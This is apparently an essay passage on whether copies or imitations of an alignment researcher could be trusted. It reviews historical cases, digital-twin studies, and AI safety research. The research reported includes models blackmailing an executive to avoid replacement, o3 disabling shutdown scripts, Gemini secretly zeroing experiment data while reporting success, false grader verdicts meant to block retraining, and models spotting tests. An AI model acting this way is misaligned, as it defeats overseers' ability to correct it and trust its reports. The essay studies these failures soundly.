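Two Soviet officers are the best-known examples of people who suddenly held decisive leverage. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US Navy ships dropped small practice charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The crew were short of air, out of touch with Moscow, and unsure whether a war had started. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, the captain ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped calm him down. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that the captain came so close to firing.

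On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command center near Moscow when a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Ground radar later showed nothing, and investigators traced the warning to sunlight on high clouds.

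Both men continued to act well in situations that neither had faced before. But they still had much of what a copy would lack. They expected to go home to their families, and a nuclear war would probably have killed them too, so restraint required no sacrifice. The submarine's captain also had a man of equal rank and different temperament beside him.

Petrov's case is an awkward example of trustworthiness. His job was to pass on what the system detected, and he reported as fact something he later admitted he had not been sure of. People admire him because he guessed correctly. A copy that dismissed a warning about an AI system on a hunch would be doing much the same, when the laboratory would rather be told about both the warning and the hunch.

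The larger difficulty is selection. If someone in such a position had started a full nuclear war, few people would be left to study the case. Suppose history contained five such moments and the person in charge had an even chance of failing each time. The chance of five good outcomes would be about 3 percent, but anyone alive to write the history would still see five good outcomes, because a failure would have left nobody to write it. The record could therefore look perfect even if people in that position were quite unreliable. Less extreme failures would leave witnesses, but success also makes a better story, and nobody has counted the officers who passed on a false alarm and left their superiors to catch the mistake.

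### Leaders who left power and leaders who stayed

When political leaders fail, many people see it. George Washington resigned as commander of a victorious army in 1783 and declined to seek a third term as president in 1796, although no law barred one. Nelson Mandela stepped down as president of South Africa in 1999 after a single term. Many foreign observers admired Robert Mugabe when he came to power in Zimbabwe in 1980, but he stayed for 37 years, until the army forced him out.

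Washington's resignation in 1783 was unusually good evidence about what he would do as president, because he had already held great power and given it up. Most people's records contain no comparable evidence. Washington also had a large estate and enormous prestige to go home to, whereas a leader who expects prison or exile has a reason to cling to office. A copy might have a similar reason to keep its influence if giving it up meant deletion.

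Famous names are a poor sample, so a systematic count is more useful. A 2020 study of presidents around the world by Mila Versteeg and colleagues found that since 2000 about a third of those who reached the end of their permitted time in office had tried to stay longer. They did so by amending or replacing the constitution, persuading judges to reinterpret it, postponing elections or installing a loyal successor, and none simply ignored the constitution. This resembles the psychologists' finding that many people cheat only as far as an excuse allows. A laboratory that gives its copies rules should expect some of them to look for a respectable interpretation that allows what they want before they break any rules.

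Like the autocrats Roger Dearnaley cites, presidents probably want power more than a researcher would. But presidents who tried to stay in office met resistance from courts, rivals and crowds, which stopped some of them. A copy whose reports nobody else could check would face much less resistance.

### A company's pledge to pause

Organizations, rather than copies of people, already hold leverage over AI development. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 and pledged in it to pause development of more powerful models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

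Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to keep unilateral commitments while competitors rushed ahead. The company replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a list of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

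Critics replied that the pledge had existed precisely to withstand competition. A promise to stop is easy to keep while stopping is unnecessary, and in their view the company abandoned this one as it was about to become hard to keep. Chris Painter of METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was more sympathetic, but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without triggering an alarm.

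Both readings fit the facts. The company's argument may be correct, but it is also the one a company under commercial pressure would find most attractive. The researcher's copies could reach a similar conclusion. If she had promised that they would stop work whenever the laboratory ignored a serious flaw, a copy might decide that stopping would only leave the work to someone less careful.

The case is limited evidence about people, because a company's commitments can change when its staff, investors or rivals change, without any change in one person's character. Anthropic also announced the revision instead of breaking the pledge in secret. If a copy openly told the laboratory that it would no longer keep a promise, the laboratory could still decide how to respond.

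## Tests of AI imitations and of models threatened with replacement

Researchers regularly threaten AI models with deletion to see what they will do, an experiment they can't run on people. Other researchers build imitations of real people and compare them with the originals. None of these programs is a faithful copy of anyone. A leading language model first learns to predict text by millions of people, and its developer then trains it with rewards to be a useful assistant. An imitation of a particular person is usually one of these models with information about that person added to its prompt, the text it reads before answering. That information is small compared with everything else the model has learned.

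### Imitations built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an AI to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants then took a personality test, completed the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family, and played five games for real money. To imitate a participant, the researchers gave a language model that person's interview transcript and told it to answer as the person would. They left out survey questions that overlapped heavily with the interview.

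People do not always give the same answer twice, so the participants answered everything again two weeks later. An imitation's normalized accuracy is its accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. In the first results, from 2024, normalized accuracy was 85 percent, compared with about 70 percent for imitations that had only demographic facts, such as age and race. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls this the strongest evidence so far that an imitation can match a particular person, but notes that it covers only recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks.

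The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the money games, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer (survey) or average choice (games) | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Imitation given demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Imitation given the interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Imitation given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
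| The same person two weeks apart | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The best imitation's normalized accuracy on the survey is 72.8/79.5, or 92 percent. Always picking the most common answer, without knowing anything about the person, would score 59.3/79.5, or 75 percent. The imitation's score is about two thirds of the way from that baseline to the person's own consistency.

Park and colleagues also found that the interview contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about another four in ten. For the other half, the model had to rely on other information or on general knowledge about people. A question about how the alignment researcher would behave as one of a thousand erasable programs would fall into that half.

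### Questions unlike the source data

A second group of imitations comes from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that these imitations were about 72 percent accurate, or 88 percent normalized, on questions the developers had held back from the same dataset.

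Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, hiring by algorithm and the sharing of misinformation, and gave the same questions to each person's imitation, or digital twin. Their accuracy score falls as the two answers get further apart. If the person picks 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin picks 6, the twin scores 0.83.

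| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Twins given hundreds of a person's answers were no more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts. The difference was 0.002, small enough to be chance. The personal answers did help the model predict which people would give higher answers than others, but the correlation was 0.2, which accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any setup was 0.23. The twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they imitated.

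*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem in predicting people's personality scores from their writing. Many models had low average errors because they predicted scores near the population average, or near their own default answer, and most people score near the average. This would be a serious flaw in an imitation of the researcher, because a laboratory would choose her for being unusual.

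Park and colleagues got better results. Their fullest imitations agreed with the person on 73 percent of survey questions and with a generic simulation on 64 percent, so the imitations did pick up something individual. The newer model they used may explain the improvement, but their test questions were also more like the material they gave it. Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren were likewise more predictable when the tests were similar.

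A well-known experiment can also be a misleading test. People tend to keep an option that has been preselected for them, and the twins in Peng and colleagues' research reproduced this effect in a classic experiment but not in a newly invented one, probably because the classic result was in their training data. An imitation that refused to give shocks in Milgram's experiment might likewise have learned from accounts of it that a decent person is supposed to refuse.

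### Imitations and temptation

The money games in Park and colleagues' study come closest to testing moral conduct under temptation. In one, a player divides money with somebody who has no say, much as the Swiss leaders did. In others, players decide whether to contribute to a common pool or repay a stranger's trust. Participants' choices on the two occasions had a correlation of 0.90, so people differed in stable ways that an imitation could have predicted. Yet the imitations built from interviews and surveys did no better than the sample average. Their correlation with people's choices was between 0.45 and 0.50, lower than the 0.56 achieved with demographic facts alone.

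Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and which values they express, but not how those values hold up when money or reputation is at stake. The Cambridge experiment with money and electric shocks showed how much the values people express can differ from how they act when money is at stake. An imitation that learned only from what the researcher told an interviewer would reproduce her account of herself. Peng and colleagues found that their twins matched people less well on questions where one answer looks more respectable, and that the twins tended to give that answer.

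But the errors do not always make people look better. In the games, the imitations' average choices were too close to the ones that earn the most money. When Park and colleagues trained an open model on other participants' choices, it contributed too much instead and gave the same answer for nearly everyone.

A more direct test would offer people a private chance to cheat and compare what they did with what their imitations predicted. Even perfect predictions would not establish how the imitations themselves would behave, because the participants would have money at stake while the imitations would only be guessing what someone else would do. An imitation working in a laboratory would be making its own choices, with leverage that its original never had.

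The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may make it worse at imitating people. *Synthetic Personalities* describes Psych-201, a 2026 benchmark whose developers found that this training made models less like people across several model families. Giving a finished chat model a persona did not improve its predictions about individuals. A laboratory that wanted a close imitation might therefore do better starting with the raw predictor, but it would then lose the assistant's safety training. Training the predictor with rewards and a penalty for straying from its original behavior is not a sure substitute, because Cohen and colleagues found evidence in a trained language model that the penalty's weaknesses may matter in practice.

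### Models told that they will be replaced

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, describes how it worked. The experimenters gave a model access to a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive was about to have the model replaced and was having an affair. The scenario left the model little choice except to accept its replacement or threaten to expose him.

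Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In a more extreme version, the executive's life was in danger and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Most models were willing to cancel it when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans. Anthropic called that version "extremely contrived" and said real deployments would usually offer better alternatives.

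The main scenario also combined two pressures. The model's instructions to serve American interests conflicted with the global strategy the company was adopting, and the model was due to be shut down at five o'clock. *Blackmail at 8 billion parameters* reports a follow-up that separated these pressures, with 100 runs per condition. The follow-up used smaller models, so the larger ones in Anthropic's study might respond differently.

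| Condition | Gemma 3 12B | Ministral 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting goal and threat of replacement | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Conflicting goal only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Threat of replacement only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both, with safety instructions | 15% | 8% | 1% |
| Both, with permission to use any strategy | 61% | 68% | Not reported |

The threat of replacement alone produced almost no blackmail. It mattered when replacement would also defeat the model's assigned goal. A copy of the researcher that was calm about its own deletion could still face this combination if, for instance, it found a dangerous flaw on Friday and believed that the laboratory would suppress its report after deleting the copy.

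Models also noticed the opportunity for blackmail much more often than they took it. Ministral 8B mentioned using the affair as leverage in 99 of 100 runs but blackmailed the executive in only 18. A laboratory that read the model's reasoning would learn that it was close to blackmail in many runs where its emails looked polite.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes simpler experiments by Palisade, a group that studies risks from AI, in which the models had no affair to exploit. OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one. Claude and Gemini models complied almost every time. Palisade observed more resistance when it told models that they would never run again. Of all these comparisons, this is the closest to the difference between archiving a copy and deleting it.

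### Results with newer models

Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero for blackmail in this evaluation (The Next Web, 2026).

For some models, the score partly reflects training on scenarios that resembled the evaluation. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 this way. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved in situations far from its training much more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on scenarios resembling the evaluation.

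Kutasov and colleagues also compared ways of training an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4. Training it on thousands of examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included careful reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on conversations in which the model advised people about their own dilemmas worked at least as well with far less data, even though those conversations looked nothing like the test. For these models, learning why actions were correct carried over to new situations better than learning from correct actions alone. This does not show that the same is true of people, but it fits the advice to ask a candidate for her reasons.

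Outside Anthropic the results vary widely:

- In *From 8B to frontier*, DeepSeek V3.2 canceled the emergency dispatch for a trapped executive in all 100 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused and identified the manipulation.
- *TrustMI* (2026) tested six open models with an explicit goal and a threat of replacement. Qwen 3.5 27B acted harmfully in 76 percent of runs, with a margin of error from 57 to 89 percent, and the other five never did.

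All of these models learned from a great deal of human writing, and they faced much the same threat. The large differences between them suggest that how a developer trains a model matters at least as much as the threat does.

### Why the models resorted to blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Anthropic's later training had accidentally rewarded this behavior. They concluded that the main cause was gaps in the training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, so it covered little of what an AI should do when it can send emails by itself. In their view, a model in a situation its training didn't cover falls back on what it learned from predicting text. It treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acts like the AI character in it, often a science-fiction AI that behaves badly.

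Two of their results support this. In a related scenario about sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if it were playing a different character. In one experiment, further training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

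A model might instead have learned the motive to save itself directly from human writing, which is full of people who lie and make threats to save themselves. This explanation would matter more for a copied person. The small models' results count against a simple version of it, because a learned fear of death should have shown up when replacement was the only pressure. But *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found blackmail in 13 of 120 runs from a specially trained version of Qwen3.6-27B whose instructions contained no goal.

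The stories about admirable AIs do not settle the question either. Many of them showed characters staying calm, setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features caused the effect. The stories may have worked by replacing a bad picture of AI, or by teaching good character that would suit a human just as well.

Experimenters could distinguish between the explanations by giving the same emails to people and to a model playing a human employee. None of these studies included people, so there is no human rate to compare with the 96 percent. The comparison would be imperfect in any case, because losing a job does not end an employee's life.

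The scenarios are artificial, which is a good reason not to read the percentages as forecasts. A few lines of instructions moved Ministral 8B from 8 to 68 percent. Artificiality is a weaker reason to discount the results for copies, because the Friday copy is in much the same position as the models in these tests. It has a deadline for its own deletion, a dangerous secret and nobody to appeal to.

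The tests are relevant to an emulation only if the models acted on motives learned from people, because an emulation would not get its character from science fiction. For an imitation, the role-playing explanation is also worrying. An imitation of the researcher would have a different name from the assistant's, and it would learn from its prompt that it was a program facing deletion. Under those conditions, a model might stop imitating her and start imitating a fictional AI. This copying failure would occur just when the laboratory most needed the imitation to be accurate.

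### False reports without a threat

A copy with leverage might also mislead the laboratory for the sake of something it believed in. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of failure and others in 14 newer models, mostly without threatening to replace them.

In one scenario, a model working at an AI company has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and its colleagues have overruled it. Many models went along with the experiment, and most of those that interfered told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro often interfered in secret. In one run, it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported a routine success, then admitted what it had done when the project leader asked whether the run had used the approved data. Asking specific questions like this would be an easy precaution with copies of people too.

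Another experiment comes closer to the researcher's job. Models had to judge whether another AI had followed its instructions, when it had refused for ethical reasons. According to the prompt, the developer would use a truthful verdict to train future models not to refuse in this way. Several Claude models usually gave the false verdict that the AI had followed its instructions. They gave it much less often when the prompt reversed the consequences, although they were judging the same conversation. Giving them an explicit option to decline reduced the false verdicts but did not eliminate them.

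Here a report's influence on future AI changed its content, and the models had nothing personal to gain. But Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, and they chose conversations about subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Their results show that such failures can happen, but give little evidence of how often they would happen in ordinary work.

### Preserving retired models

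Developers usually respond to such findings by changing the model, but Anthropic has also tried to change the situation the model faces. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), it promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of those it used heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so a retired model can be run again if its weights are kept. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record its preferences, but it did not commit to acting on them.

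The company's reasons included the risk that a model would misbehave to avoid replacement and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It argued that developers should train models to take retirement more calmly and also make retirement less alarming.

Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full case. The company retired the model on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users. In its interview, Claude Opus 3 described itself as at peace with retirement and asked for a place to publish essays, which Anthropic provided. Anthropic warns that such answers may depend on the setting and on how much the model trusts the company. The company has not promised to keep other models available in the same way.

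Neither announcement reports an experiment on whether the promise makes models behave better. An experimenter could easily test this by adding the promise to the blackmail scenario and counting again how often models resort to blackmail. Palisade found that models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again, which gives some reason to expect the promise to have an effect.

The promise would do less for the Friday copy than it seems to, because a model's weights correspond to the file from which the laboratory starts every copy, and the laboratory would keep that file anyway. The Friday copy could lose its memories of the week. To prevent that, the laboratory would have to save the copy's state at the end of its work.

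A promise like this also depends on whoever makes it. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi relays the objection that the commitment would end if Anthropic failed, which ties the models' fate to the company's. He suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights. Emulations of people would need a similar outside guarantee.

### Tests that the subject recognizes

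In early 2024, Claude 3 Opus answered a question about pizza toppings using a sentence that testers had hidden in hundreds of pages of essays. It added that somebody might have inserted the sentence to see whether it was paying attention. Nadeau's *AI pulls back the curtain* traces how common such remarks became over the next two years. When researchers asked 2025 models whether a task had been a test or real work, the models answered correctly about 75 percent of the time.

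Suspecting a test can change a model's behavior in either direction. Nadeau describes a model that suspected a test and refused to help intimidate a Black family. He also describes a run in which Claude Opus 4 noticed that the blackmail scenario was artificial but blackmailed the executive anyway. Across Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that the situation was a test.

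Belief may not have caused that difference, since whatever led the model to call a scenario real could also have affected what it did. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tried changing the belief directly. When the prompt didn't say whether the scenario was real, the Qwen model blackmailed the executive in 13 of 120 runs. When the prompt described the mailbox as a live corporate account, the count was 8, 13 or 20, depending on where the statement appeared, so the statement had no clear effect. But even without it, this model rarely wrote that it was in a test, so there was little suspicion to remove.

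A model that doesn't mention a test may still suspect one. Lynch and colleagues picked their main examples from runs in which the model never mentioned a test, but they could not rule out that it had noticed. An emulation could hide its suspicions as easily as a person can.

A copy of an alignment researcher would be especially hard to fool, because designing such tests might have been part of her job. If it suspects that the laboratory is watching, it may behave as she did when watched, and the test would only add another example of how she behaves under observation.

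Tests also deter a copy less when it is good at spotting them. Suppose that the laboratory again stages fifty tests for every real opportunity, and that the copy classifies 75 percent of each kind correctly. When an opportunity looks real to the copy, the odds that it is a test are 50 × 0.25 to 1 × 0.75, or about 17 to 1, so the copy still has good reason not to cheat if the penalty for failing a test is substantial. If the copy is right 99 percent of the time, the odds are 50 × 0.01 to 1 × 0.99, or about 1 to 2, so an opportunity that looks real probably is real. To restore odds of 17 to 1, the laboratory would have to stage about 1,650 tests for every real opportunity.

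Nadeau suggests recording the exact circumstances in which an AI misbehaved and testing newer models in them. This would suit emulations well, because the laboratory could save a copy's state just before each important decision and rerun it later. Nothing in the original scene would look staged, because it really happened. But the method only works for situations that have already come up, so it couldn't test how a copy would respond to a new temptation before some copy had faced it for real.
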